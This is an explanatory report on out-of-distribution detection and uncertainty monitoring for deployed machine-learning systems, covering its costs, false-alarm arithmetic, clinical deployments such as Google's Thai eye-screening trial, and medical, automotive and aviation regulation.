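The 2026 review by Naveed and colleagues also gives the broadest recent picture of commercial tools. It draws on 37 academic sources and 57 others, mostly product websites. Its catalogue lists 60 tools, including 24 hosted commercial platforms, 22 open-source tools and four services from cloud providers.

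The cloud services mostly offer the kinds of monitoring described above. The review lists Amazon's SageMaker Model Monitor as a tool that runs statistical tests, measures distances between distributions and sends alerts. Amazon's SageMaker Clarify monitors fairness and changes in which inputs most influence predictions. Some services, including Microsoft's Azure service, can check a model's performance against true labels when the customer has them.

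It is less clear whether any of these services gives each input an OOD score. Naveed and colleagues used "out of distribution detection" as a search term for their review, but it is not among the 15 properties or nine detection techniques they sort their findings into. A detector could still belong to a broader category, such as "classifier-based detection", which includes trained models that flag anomalous behaviour. The review also lists communicating prediction uncertainty and detecting previously unseen behaviour as open problems. This is fairly good evidence that OOD scores are not a standard feature of monitoring products.

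The review is much weaker evidence about how many deployed systems contain such a detector, because it counts publications and tools, not deployments. A manufacturer can build a detector into its product without publishing anything. Naveed and colleagues also left out some commercial websites whose terms restrict research use. Only one source dealt with models that run on local devices such as sensors or vehicles, where engineers may have more reason to check each input, particularly in regulated products.

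Monitoring products for generative AI systems such as chatbots are now a large part of the market, and 50 of the 94 sources cover them. These products often use one language model to rate another's answers, record an AI agent's steps, or block responses that break a rule. They usually check whether an answer is good or safe rather than whether the input was unfamiliar.

### How well do the products work?

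Few sources provide evidence that their monitoring works. Of the 78 that present a tool or method, 45 report no formal evaluation, 24 report tests on stored data or under controlled conditions, and only nine report an evaluation in live production. Product websites often cite the number of customers instead. Coralogix, for example, claims that more than 4,000 teams use its platform, which doesn't show how many failures the platform catches.

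Convenience seems a more likely reason for practitioners to prefer drift tests to OOD detectors than a record of success in use. The published evidence for such a record is weak, though companies may have better evidence that they keep private. A drift test needs only the data, so it works with any model, while many OOD detectors need a neural network's logits or features. In the 2022 survey, 60% of respondents used neural networks, but 56% used decision trees, which have no such features.

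### Why monitoring is difficult for organisations

Asked to describe their main problems with monitoring in their own words, practitioners in the 2022 survey most often mentioned having to build their own tools and having trouble choosing metrics. Many had no experience of monitoring models. Leest and colleagues cite another survey in which 77% of respondents had either no monitoring tools or only custom-built ones. That figure is unrelated to the 77% who said in 2025 that they monitored their systems.

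The 2025 respondents had similar complaints, although only about a third of them (roughly 31 people) answered the question about difficulties. Of the problems they described, 40% concerned the extra work and cost of monitoring, including false alarms that wear people out. Another 31% concerned setup, such as choosing alert thresholds, and 21% concerned connecting the tools to existing systems. One participant who worked on a system that answers questions from documents said generic monitors were not feasible because correct answers vary so much between subjects.

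Even a correct alarm may be hard to act on. Suppose the bank's monitor shows that the average predicted risk of default has jumped. The cause could be a broken data feed, a new advertising campaign, a software update or a real change in the economy. Leest and colleagues explain that engineers typically have to compare error messages from several systems, contact the teams that supply the data and consult experts in the business. In the 2025 survey, about 40% of respondents said finding and fixing a problem took at least three days.

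Finding the cause of a problem was the most common difficulty in the 2026 review, mentioned in 31 sources. Organisational and skill gaps came next, with 30. These include confusion about who investigates an alert and who is allowed to change the model. The counts are only a rough guide to how common each difficulty is, because about a quarter of all mentions came from product websites, and vendors have an interest in describing problems that their products solve. But the studies based on interviews with practitioners also report unclear responsibilities and difficulty finding causes.

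An OOD detector would add another threshold to set and another alarm to investigate, usually without an explanation of what made the input unusual. The 2025 survey listed eight possible improvements to monitoring tools, and respondents most often chose automatic setup. None of the eight concerned uncertainty or unfamiliar inputs, so the survey doesn't show whether practitioners would welcome an OOD detector. Naveed and colleagues found that practitioners still had trouble with drift, despite years of research and many available tools. They had too little data to tell whether the cause was lack of awareness, immature products, cost or something else.

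## What does it cost to act on a warning?

A team that adds an OOD detector to its product must either pay people to check what it flags or have the product reject some inputs it could have handled. The expense of checking and the number of inputs rejected unnecessarily both depend heavily on how rare unfamiliar inputs are.

### Rare inputs and false alarms

Suppose a photo service receives 100,000 pictures a month, of which 100 are unfamiliar. Its detector uses the standard threshold, which accepts 95% of familiar inputs, so it raises false alarms on 4,995 of the 99,900 familiar pictures. If its FPR95 is 60%, it catches 40 of the unfamiliar pictures and accepts the other 60. Fewer than 1% of the 5,035 alarms are therefore real. At two minutes per alarm, staff would spend about 168 hours on them, or more than four hours for each unfamiliar picture they found.

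A better detector would hardly help at this threshold. Even one that caught all 100 would raise 5,095 alarms, only 2% of them real. If $\pi$ is the share of inputs that are unfamiliar, $d$ the share of those that the detector catches and $f$ the share of familiar inputs it wrongly flags, then

$$\text{share of alarms that are real} = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}.$$

Half the alarms are real when $f = d\,\pi/(1-\pi)$. For the detector that catches 40 pictures, $f$ would have to be 0.04%, or about 40 false alarms instead of 4,995. For the perfect detector, it would have to be 0.1%. With a stricter threshold, an imperfect detector would also miss more unfamiliar pictures, so its false-alarm rate would have to be lower still. Such a threshold is also hard to set accurately, because 0.04% of 10,000 familiar test images is only four images.

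With the false-alarm rate still at 5%, the result changes a great deal if unfamiliar inputs are more common.

| Unfamiliar inputs per 100,000 | Real alarms if the detector catches 40% | Real alarms if it catches all |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.8% | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | 7.5% | 16.8% |
| 10,000 | 47.1% | 69.0% |

The same arithmetic applies to disease screening. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) checked a Google system that looks for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. Among readable photographs, the system caught 97.0% of severe cases and wrongly flagged 3.6% of the rest. Severe disease appeared in 3.7% of the photographs, so about half of the system's severe gradings were correct. If it had appeared in only one in 1,000, fewer than 3% of those gradings would have been correct.

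### When is a review worth its price?

A low share of real alarms does not by itself make a detector useless, since missing an unfamiliar input may cost far more than checking a familiar one. Suppose a review costs 5, in any unit, and an error costs 100. If the classifier's answer has probability $p$ of being right, accepting it has an expected cost of $100(1-p)$. Review is cheaper when this exceeds 5, which means when $p$ is below 95%. More generally, a system should ask for a review when

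$$p < 1 - \frac{\text{cost of a review}}{\text{cost of an error}}.$$

This is Chow's rule, named after the engineer C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that read printed characters. It assumes that reviewers are always right and that correct answers cost nothing.

A risk–coverage curve plots the error rate among answered inputs against the share of inputs the model answers, as the confidence threshold varies. The rule picks a point on this curve. Suppose a well-calibrated classifier labels 1,000 pictures, 600 of them with 99% confidence, 200 with 96%, 100 with 90% and 100 with 70%. The table gives four points on its curve, with the total cost of errors and reviews at each.

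| Lowest confidence answered | Coverage | Errors | Risk | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 60% | 6 | 1.0% | 2,600 |
| 96% | 80% | 14 | 1.8% | 2,400 |
| 90% | 90% | 24 | 2.7% | 2,900 |
| 70% | 100% | 54 | 5.4% | 5,400 |

Chow's rule gives the cheapest policy, which is to answer the 800 pictures with at least 96% confidence and send the other 200 to review. The curve alone isn't enough to find this point, because it doesn't include costs. If errors cost only 20, the threshold would fall to 75%, and the classifier should answer 900 pictures.

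The rule can make costly choices if the classifier's confidence is not calibrated. If the classifier is right about only 90% of the pictures to which it gives 96% confidence, answering those 200 produces 20 errors and costs 2,000, while reviewing them would cost 1,000. If it were underconfident and gave the 600 easiest pictures 94% confidence instead of 99%, the rule would send them all to review, at a cost of 3,000 instead of 600. *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues, 2021) describes the same problem in cancer diagnosis, using an imagined system that consults a doctor when it estimates more than a 5% chance of being wrong. Underconfidence would waste the doctor's time, while overconfidence could lead to unnecessary treatment or leave a patient without needed treatment.

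Reviewers also make mistakes. In *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022), regional retina specialists checked every image that Google's system read at nine Thai primary care sites. The specialists' accuracy for vision-threatening disease was 93.5%, and the system's was 94.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With the costs above, a reviewer who is wrong 6.5% of the time raises the full cost of a review to 11.5, which lowers the threshold from 95% to 88.5%. Reviewers may be wrong more often on difficult cases.

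If every unfamiliar picture causes an error, reviewing all 5,035 of the photo service's alarms costs 25,175 and saves 4,000 by preventing 40 errors. The reviews would break even if an error cost about 126 times as much as a review. That ratio seems too high for sorting holiday photographs, but it could be reasonable for a missed cancer.

This calculation ignores ordinary mistakes among the 4,995 familiar pictures. If the classifier mislabelled 5% of them, reviewers would also correct about 250 other errors, and the benefit would rise to almost 29,000. The reviews would then be worthwhile, but mostly because the detector finds wrong answers rather than unfamiliar inputs. A team in this position should compare the detector with the classifier's plain confidence score, which may find those errors more cheaply.

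### Computing time

Computing the uncertainty estimate also takes time and hardware. Bhatt and colleagues describe ensembles as one of the methods that need the most computation. If one network takes 20 milliseconds, an ensemble of five takes 100 milliseconds when the networks run one after another, or about 20 milliseconds with five times the hardware. A camera that records 30 frames a second leaves 33 milliseconds for each frame, so the team would need the extra hardware or a smaller network. Ten passes with Monte Carlo dropout would take 200 milliseconds if the processor could not run them in parallel.

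Scores from a single pass take much less computation. The energy score adds only a short sum to what the classifier already computes. A nearest-neighbour detector stores 25.6 million numbers for CIFAR-10, or about 100 megabytes at four bytes each, which fits easily on a server but may exceed the memory of a small sensor.

Teams can reduce the average computation by running the extra networks only when the first one gives a low confidence score. If a tenth of inputs go through four more networks, the average is 1.4 passes per input instead of five. However, an image of an aeroplane that the first network labels a cat with high confidence would never reach the others. The extra passes may also add little, because most uncertainty methods were barely better than one ordinary network at finding errors on clean ImageNet photographs.

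Uploading data can cause more delay than computation. Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* reports that when Google tried its eye-screening system in Thailand, each image took 60 to 90 seconds to upload. An extra second of computing would have added less than 2% to that time.

### Rejected photographs in Thai clinics

*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020) is a rare published account of what happens when a deployed model refuses inputs. Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics in the Thai trial over eight months. Thailand had about 200 retina specialists for some 4.5 million people with diabetes. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist, who could take up to ten weeks to reply. Google's system was expected to give a result in under ten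 minutes.

Google had trained the model on high-quality scans and designed it to reject poor ones. Dark or blurred photographs are a typical case of covariate shift, and rejecting them is a form of selective prediction, although this filter checked image quality and did not detect new classes. Nurses screened dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. The system rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, a 2020 article in *MIT Technology Review*.

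Clinics told patients with rejected images to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or could not easily take time off work. The nurses were frustrated, especially when they thought a rejected image showed a healthy eye, and they sometimes spent time retaking or editing rejected images. NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI* reports that some nurses discouraged patients from joining the study because a referral could require so much time, money and travel. They worried about referrals for suspected disease as well as for unreadable images. Slow connections also delayed screening, and one nurse said her clinic had screened only ten patients in the first two hours of a day.

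During the study, the researchers changed the procedure so that eye specialists reviewed unreadable images alongside the patient's medical records, instead of the system automatically referring every such patient (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). This spared some patients an unnecessary trip but took more of the specialists' time. The system also let nurses identify a positive result at once and refer the patient sooner.

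Some of the rejections may have been justified, because a blur can hide signs of disease. Brant and colleagues report that in India, the same company's system called 20.9% of 4,537 sampled images unreadable for retinopathy, while human graders called 13.1% unreadable. The graders could therefore read at least 351 (37%) of the 947 images that the system rejected. The developers had set a strict threshold to protect diagnostic accuracy, and Brant and colleagues note that each institution could choose a different one. The system rejected 32.5% of images from patients over 60, against 14.9% from younger patients.

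Other quality filters also make many mistakes. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* tested a commercial product on 20,489 eyes that field workers photographed with handheld cameras across India. Its filter caught 65% of the unreadable eyes, and about 59% of its warnings were correct. These figures imply that roughly 16% of the eyes were unreadable. If only one in 1,000 eyes had been unreadable, less than 1% of the same filter's warnings would have been correct.

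### Do people decide better when they see uncertainty?

A system can show its uncertainty and leave the decision to the user instead of refusing an input. This works only if the display improves the user's decisions, and experiments have given mixed results.

*Engaging with AI* (2025) compared several interface features for high-stakes decisions and found that showing the AI's confidence significantly improved users' performance. Asking users for feedback did not, and showing past performance had a borderline effect. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) divided 210 people among five conditions and had them judge whether an AI had placed things correctly on a board. People decided best when the AI hedged its statements or they could see the board themselves, but they found these versions the least smooth to use. With generic messages, they accepted nearly everything and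 found the exchange the most fluent. They also rated the AI's understanding of them at 4.08 out of 5 with generic messages and 3.24 with hedged ones. A company that chose a version by user satisfaction would probably pick the generic messages, which led to the worst decisions.

The way a system presents uncertainty also affects how people use its answers. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), a large experiment with answers from language models, compared showing uncertainty for individual tokens (words or word fragments), for the relations in an answer, and for the answer as a whole. Marking tokens made people agree with the AI more often without making them better at finding its errors. A plausible explanation is that the unmarked words looked verified. Marking relations did not increase agreement, but it made people follow fewer links and search the web less. Marking relations and rating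 the whole answer both lowered people's confidence in their own final answers.

Lower confidence can be useful if it makes people check more, but measuring confidence is a poor substitute for measuring decisions. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) gave specialists forecasts without uncertainty, with uncertainty, and with both uncertainty and a record of past forecasts. The specialists were significantly less confident when the forecasts included uncertainty, and adding the record did not significantly restore their confidence. Their confidence was not significantly related to how well they did the task, but the sample appears to have been small, so the study may have missed a modest relation.

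Some experiments include few of the cases that matter most, those in which a person needs to reject an AI's wrong answer. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) studied how an AI's displayed confidence affects people's own. Its participants were mostly accurate and tended to agree with the AI, so the study provides little evidence on whether confidence scores help people reject wrong answers.

Even a display that people understand may not change what they do. For *Considerations for Visualizing Uncertainty in Clinical Machine Learning Models* (2021), Harrigan, Morgenshtern and colleagues interviewed five clinicians about a model that predicts cardiac arrest in the next ten minutes. The clinicians said they would always reassess a patient whose predicted risk was rising, however uncertain the prediction. All five stressed the importance of knowing which measurements had caused a change in the uncertainty.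 Four said they were less inclined to consider the model's output when they knew of a data problem, such as a sensor that had fallen off. Five interviews at one children's hospital can't establish how clinicians behave in general, but they illustrate a case in which a better uncertainty estimate would have little value, because the clinician would reassess the patient anyway.

### Cheaper responses

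A team may be able to lower these costs by ranking its alarms so that reviewers start with the strangest inputs. If 30 of the photo service's 40 real alarms were among the 200 highest-scoring ones, reviewing only those 200 would cost 1,000 and prevent errors worth 3,000. If the real alarms were spread evenly through the list, the top 200 would contain only one or two. AUROC and FPR95 don't show which case applies, so a team would have to measure the share of real alarms at the top of its own list.

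Ranking alarms for human review suits decisions that can wait. An insurer can hold an unusual claim until the next day, but a machine on a fast production line has to act before anyone can review the alarm. Ranking also leaves the lower-scoring alarms unchecked, which may be acceptable for misfiled photographs but not for possible tumours.

A poor detector can still be worth using if the response to its alarms is cheap enough. Acting on the photo service's 5,035 alarms prevents errors that would cost 4,000 in total, so a response that prevents those errors pays for itself if it costs less than about 0.8 per alarm. Human review, at 5 per alarm, is too expensive, but automatically requesting another photograph might be worthwhile.

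*A deep learning system for detecting diabetic retinopathy across the disease spectrum* shows how well acting on a warning can work. The system, DeepDR, checked image quality while 1,294 patients over 65 were still at the camera. It flagged 1,487 of 5,176 photographs (28.7%) as poor, a higher rate than in the Thai trial. The operator retook each one, and 71.6% of the new photographs were adequate, which left only about 8% of the original total unusable. With the better photographs, the system's sensitivity for mild disease rose from 78.5% to 87.6%.

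Retaking a photograph helps only if the problem is with the photograph. If a patient has an eye disease that the system was not trained on, a sharper photograph will still show an unfamiliar disease, and someone will have to examine the patient.

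## What do medical, driving and aviation systems use, and what do the rules require?

Makers of medical devices, driverless cars and aircraft usually have to satisfy a regulator, so rules could require them to use an OOD detector. Few current rules mention OOD detection by name, but most require a maker to specify the conditions in which its product works and to plan for what happens outside them.

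### What medical devices show clinicians

Between January 2016 and October 2023, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared 104 AI products that help clinicians interpret medical images. About 59% were triage tools, which flag scans for a radiologist to read first, and 19% marked suspicious areas on the image. Most products gave a yes-or-no result, such as "suspected bleeding in the brain". Others gave a category or a score, such as a number from 1 to 10.

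A suspicion score of 2 out of 10 means that the model found little sign of cancer, but it doesn't measure how uncertain the model is. A scan showing an implant unlike any in the training data could get a 2 as easily as an ordinary healthy scan. One of the 104 products showed clinicians similar images from a reference collection, which might help them notice that a scan has no close match. There seems to be no public count of how many products estimate their uncertainty or check for unfamiliar inputs.

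Triage tools may have less need for checks that detect unusual scans, because a radiologist still reads every scan. If the tool fails to flag an unusual one, the radiologist reads it in the normal order. The delay can still harm a stroke patient, but the risk is smaller than if the patient were sent home because of the software's answer. The FDA has reminded clinicians that triage tools for blocked brain arteries cannot rule out a blockage.

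The number of devices has since grown much faster than the evidence about them. The FDA had cleared or approved 1,357 AI devices by December 2025, but *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) links only 34 of them to registered trials. In 28 of those, the main measure was diagnostic accuracy or another indirect sign of benefit. The researchers found the trials through links in the FDA's summaries, so they would have missed any that a summary left out, but even a large undercount would leave most devices without a registered trial.

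Most AI medical devices reach the US market through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. If the older device has no OOD detector, the new one presumably doesn't need one. A detector would also be another component for the maker to test and explain, so the route may slightly discourage adding one.

### Products that decline some cases

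Some medical products reject inputs. IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised in 2018, checks retinal photographs for diabetic retinopathy without a specialist and gives no diagnosis if their quality is too poor. In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018), it gave a result for 96.1% of the primary care patients whose photographs human experts could grade. Staff could retake photographs and dilate patients' pupils, which probably helped it avoid the frequent rejections that Google's system produced in Thai clinics.

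ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European certification in 2022. It writes a final report on a chest X-ray only when it is highly confident that nothing is abnormal, and leaves every other X-ray to a radiologist. *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner et al., 2023) tested it on X-rays of 1,529 patients from four Danish hospitals. ChestLink correctly cleared 120 of the 429 normal X-rays and wrongly cleared ten of the 1,100 abnormal ones. Its sensitivity for abnormal X-rays was 99.1%, against 72% for the radiologists' original reports.

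In the terms of selective prediction, ChestLink had a coverage of 8.5%, since it answered 130 of 1,529 cases, and a risk of 7.7%, since ten of those answers were wrong. The risk seems high for a system that answered so few cases because 72% of the X-rays were abnormal. With the same error rates, in a clinic where 900 of 1,000 patients had normal X-rays, it would correctly clear about 252 X-rays and wrongly clear about one. Its coverage would then be 25% and its risk only 0.4%. A buyer therefore can't rely on either figure from a hospital with a different mix of patients.

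Neither product's filter is a general test for unfamiliar inputs. IDx-DR's filter checks image quality, and ChestLink can classify a diseased X-ray as normal with high confidence because the disease was missing from its training data.

### Medical research on uncertainty

Researchers have tested many more uncertainty methods than manufacturers are known to sell. In radiotherapy, software often outlines tumours and nearby organs before treatment, and a bad outline could send radiation to the wrong place. Wahid, Kaffey and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Uncertainty Quantification in Radiotherapy Applications*, found 56 studies of uncertainty methods, half of them about outlining. Monte Carlo dropout was the most common method, at 32% of those reported, followed by ensembles at 16%.

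Most of these studies tried to find the model's failures, and only a few examined OOD detection. 7% tested a model on several datasets from outside the source of its training data, while 55% used a separate test set from a single internal source. A hospital considering such software would learn little from the internal tests about how the uncertainty estimates behave on its own scanner.

The test sets were also small, with a median of 25 patients. Even if an uncertainty method worked for all 25, its true failure rate could be as high as 11% at the 95% confidence level. These studies can show that a method is promising, but they don't provide nearly enough evidence to let software skip a doctor's check.

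Lechuga López, Elsharief and colleagues (2025) write in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning in Healthcare* that uncertainty methods are still not common practice in clinical applications. They partly blame a shortage of methods adapted to clinical tasks.

A recent policy proposal also suggests that checks for patients unfamiliar to a device are not yet standard. *Generalization Uncertainty in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Coleman, 2026), a paper for the US think tank Paragon Health Institute, proposes developing a voluntary check called Digital Similarity Analysis. It would compare a patient's image with the data used to train and test the device. If the image was an outlier, the doctor could avoid the device, get its answer checked or give the answer less weight.

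This is OOD detection under another name. Coleman argues for it mainly because a patient can belong to a well-represented age or ethnic group and still have unusual anatomy, so a broad mix of patients in the training data isn't enough. He also wants the check to detect differences in equipment and technique. Those may be easier to detect, because the OpenMIBOOD tests suggested that a detector can respond strongly to a new scanner but poorly to a new type of cell. The doctor would need the manufacturer's cooperation, because hospitals don't normally have a device's training data.

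### What the FDA asks of manufacturers

The FDA's most relevant document is a draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). In it, the FDA warns that a device's performance can change when its inputs differ from those used in development, and that users may not notice. It recommends that the labelling include:

- compatible scanners or other input devices, and how to use them to acquire images
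- performance figures with confidence intervals, broken down by patient group, site and equipment where appropriate
- known limitations, such as having few training examples of a rare form of a disease
- instructions for monitoring tools, if the device's safety depends on users monitoring it

A confidence interval here describes uncertainty about the device's average performance, not about its result for one patient. If a device is right on 270 of 300 test scans, its accuracy is 90%, give or take about 3.4 percentage points. That interval is the same for a patient with ordinary lungs and one with a condition absent from the model's training data. The labelling recommendations don't include an uncertainty estimate for each patient, although a maker that displays extra measures should explain them.

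A hospital can use the list of compatible equipment to catch some OOD inputs in advance. It can see that its new scanner isn't on the list without any statistics. The list doesn't help when a rare disease appears in an image from an approved scanner.

The FDA took comments on the draft until April 2025, then put the final version on its lower-priority list for fiscal 2026. In October 2026, the agency made finishing it a top priority for the next 12 months, as Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. The draft's recommendations are non-binding.

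*Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which is already final, covers plans in which a manufacturer gets approval in advance for specified changes to its AI. Such plans could make monitoring more useful, because a company that found its software performed poorly with a new scanner could retrain it under the approved plan without applying to the FDA again.

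The FDA has reduced its demands in other ways too. In January 2026, it withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to Mondaq's *"Deregulation" On The Menu* (2026). It also removed a discussion of automation bias, people's tendency to trust software too readily, from its guidance on decision-support tools. Mondaq's *FDA "Cuts Red Tape" On Clinical Decision Support Software And Wearable Products* (2026) reports that the FDA's commissioner wanted to regulate AI less and emphasise monitoring products after sale. That emphasis favours tracking a device's results over time more than checking each patient's image.

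Generative AI makes unfamiliar inputs harder to avoid, because a user can type almost anything. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency considers it impractical to test every conceivable input. It is exploring an approach modelled on how clinicians are trained, with general tests of knowledge and safe behaviour followed by evidence from real or realistic clinical use. The discussion paper doesn't commit the agency to this approach.

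US medical rules therefore leave OOD detection optional. A manufacturer can use it to help show that a device is safe, but can also rely on a narrow intended use, a list of supported scanners and a doctor who reads every image.

### Design domains and safe stops in driving

An automated car's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which its maker intends it to drive itself, such as certain streets, speeds and weather. While the car drives, a runtime monitor checks whether those conditions still hold and whether the sensors and computers are working. If either check fails and no human driver takes over, the car makes a minimal-risk stop, for example by pulling over.

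Operational design domain is usually abbreviated ODD, which is easy to confuse with OOD, but the two ideas are different. If a company approves its cars for dry weather on mapped city streets, but its training data include plenty of rain, then rain is outside the ODD without being out-of-distribution.

| | Resembles the training data | Does not resemble them |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the design domain | Ordinary traffic on a dry street | A person in a dinosaur costume crossing that street |
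| Outside the design domain | Ordinary traffic in the rain | A flooded street |

A car can use a rain sensor and a map to check whether it is within its design domain, with software that engineers can test in the normal way. Detecting unusual inputs, such as a person in a costume, requires something like an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector. A car can therefore have an excellent monitor for its design domain but no way to detect such inputs.

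ISO 21448, published in 2022, is one of three industry documents that address unknown situations. It covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as when a working camera captures a pedestrian but the software misreads the image. It divides situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Under the standard, developers should make the known hazards safe and search for unknown ones through test drives, simulation and analysis until the remaining risk is acceptable. They should also keep monitoring for new hazards after release.

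Much of that search can take place away from the road. A company might discover from recorded drives that people sometimes wear dinosaur costumes, add examples to its training data and test the new version. This reduces the number of situations that are unfamiliar to the car, but it doesn't give the car a way to recognise those that remain.

ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, adds guidance on safety requirements for AI components, the suitability of their training data and safety measures during operation. UL 4600, first published in 2020, centres on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a vehicle is acceptably safe. The case has to cover situations where the vehicle leaves its design domain or encounters something its designers did not foresee. UL 4600 also calls for measurements that test the argument's assumptions once vehicles are in use. If a company assumes its cars will meet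 an unrecognisable object once every 10,000 miles but they meet one every 1,000 miles, it has to revisit that part of the case.

None of the three prescribes a particular OOD detector, and companies generally follow them voluntarily. Some binding rules require the simpler checks. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping, requires the system to recognise when the driver needs to take over and to bring the car to a safe stop if the driver doesn't respond. The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles require the system to detect the limits of its design domain and perform a minimal-risk manoeuvre. These rules push carmakers towards runtime monitors and safe stops, but don't require the monitors to measure how unfamiliar a scene is.

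### What driverless operators disclose

Companies that run driverless cars also rely on people. Waymo, which operates robotaxis in several US cities, says its cars can request advice from remote staff in ambiguous situations, such as a confusing set of traffic cones. The staff answer questions or suggest a path, but the car's software remains in control of the driving. Waymo has not published a full account of what triggers a request, so outsiders can't tell how much it depends on OOD scores, low confidence or hand-written rules.

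A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 showed a weakness of this arrangement. Waymo had designed its cars to treat dead traffic lights as four-way stops, but they sometimes asked staff to confirm. The company said its cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dead lights that day, but that a surge of these requests caused delays and added to congestion.

Such a service needs enough staff for peak demand, which can be far above the average. Suppose 1,000 cars each ask for a minute of help once an hour. If the requests are evenly spread, about 17 people are busy at any time. If all the cars ask within the same five minutes, the company needs 200 people to handle the requests as they arrive. Unfamiliar conditions such as power cuts, floods and street festivals often affect many cars at once, so a cautious detector could produce the most requests when staff are already overloaded.

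Kyle Vogt, then chief executive of the now-closed robotaxi service Cruise, wrote in 2023 that its cars received remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time on average in complex urban areas. That isn't a rate of OOD inputs, since a car may need help with a familiar obstacle such as a double-parked lorry.

A minimal-risk response can itself be dangerous if the car's software misclassifies the situation. In October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her and stopped. The Cruise car's software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. An alarm about an unusual scene would have prevented the dragging only if it had made the car stay stopped.

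Other failures happen in familiar situations. Waymo recalled 672 cars in 2024 after one drove into a telephone pole in Phoenix. The software had given the pole too low a damage score, which is its estimate of how much harm a collision would do. A telephone pole is an ordinary object, so even a perfect OOD detector would not have flagged it.

### What European aviation guidance asks

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) comes closest to asking for OOD detection directly. Its 2024 guidance for machine-learning applications covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. Under the guidance, developers should define an operational design domain for the learned component as well as for the whole system. While the component is running, the system should check that the component's inputs stay within the ranges and distribution for which its performance holds. The system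 should also indicate its confidence in its outputs.

Suppose a camera system helps pilots find a runway. An altimeter can show that the aircraft is within the range of altitudes used in training, and a clock can show that it is daytime. But if all the training pictures with a low sun show dry runways, low-sun glare from a wet runway could fall outside the training distribution even though the altitude and hour are each within range. A distribution check has to detect such combinations.

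The guidance is a concept paper and has no legal force by itself. In November 2025, EASA built on it with NPA 2025-07, its first formal proposal for rules on AI trustworthiness. The proposal sets out general specifications, and EASA planned a second one to apply them to particular fields of aviation. This gives developers a strong reason to work on monitoring, because they can expect questions about it when they seek approval.

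### Why a detector is hard to certify

Aviation authorities normally expect engineers to trace each part of a program to a requirement and test that it meets it. A neural network that recognises runways has no particular line of code that does this, so engineers can't check it that way. Adding an OOD detector to switch the network off when it is likely to fail leaves a similar problem, because the developer has to show that the detector works, and most detectors are also learned from data or use features from the same network.

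The arithmetic is demanding. If unfamiliar scenes occur $r$ times per flight hour, a share $q$ of them makes the network give a dangerous answer, and the detector misses a share $m$ of those, then safety requires

$$r\,q\,m \le t,$$

where $t$ is the highest acceptable rate of dangerous failures. Suppose an unfamiliar scene occurs once in 1,000 flight hours and half of them lead to a dangerous answer, so $rq$ is 0.0005 per hour. The targets below are the usual ones for large aeroplanes. The last column is the number of dangerous unfamiliar scenes that the detector would have to catch in a test, without missing any, to support the required miss rate with 95% confidence. It is roughly $3/m$.

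| Effect of a failure | Highest rate per flight hour | Highest miss rate | Scenes in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | 2% | 150 |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 0.02% | 15,000 |
| Catastrophic | 1 in 1 billion | 0.0002% | 1.5 million |

For comparison, the best detector on ICONIC-444's industrial images missed 20% of non-food objects while rejecting 5% of familiar inputs. That miss rate is ten times the limit in the first row and 1,000 times the limit in the second. The two tasks are very different, but a moderate improvement in AUROC would not close a gap this large.

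Choosing the 15,000 scenes is a bigger problem than collecting them. The calculation works only if they are a random sample of the unfamiliar scenes that aircraft will encounter, and nobody has a list of those to sample from. A developer can photograph wet runways, snow and stray animals, but the detector is meant for cases the developer didn't foresee. The theory of OOD detection doesn't help much, because its guarantees depend on assumptions about how far unfamiliar inputs are from familiar ones.

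A second detector helps less if it uses the same network's features as the first, because it will often miss the same scenes. If two detectors each miss 1% of dangerous scenes and their mistakes are independent, together they miss one in 10,000. If the second misses half of the scenes that the first misses, together they miss one in 200.

False alarms add to the difficulty. At ten frames a second, a camera system processes 36,000 frames an hour, and a detector that wrongly flags 5% of them would raise 1,800 alarms. Combining several frames before raising an alarm would reduce that number, but many of the errors would persist because consecutive frames look alike.

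Engineers can avoid some of this by checking the network's output instead of its input. In runtime assurance, a simpler system that is easier to verify takes over if the complex one is about to do something unsafe. For example, conventional software could compare the runway position from the camera with a satellite fix and the runway's published location. If they disagreed by more than a set distance, the aircraft would ignore the camera, whether or not the picture was unfamiliar.

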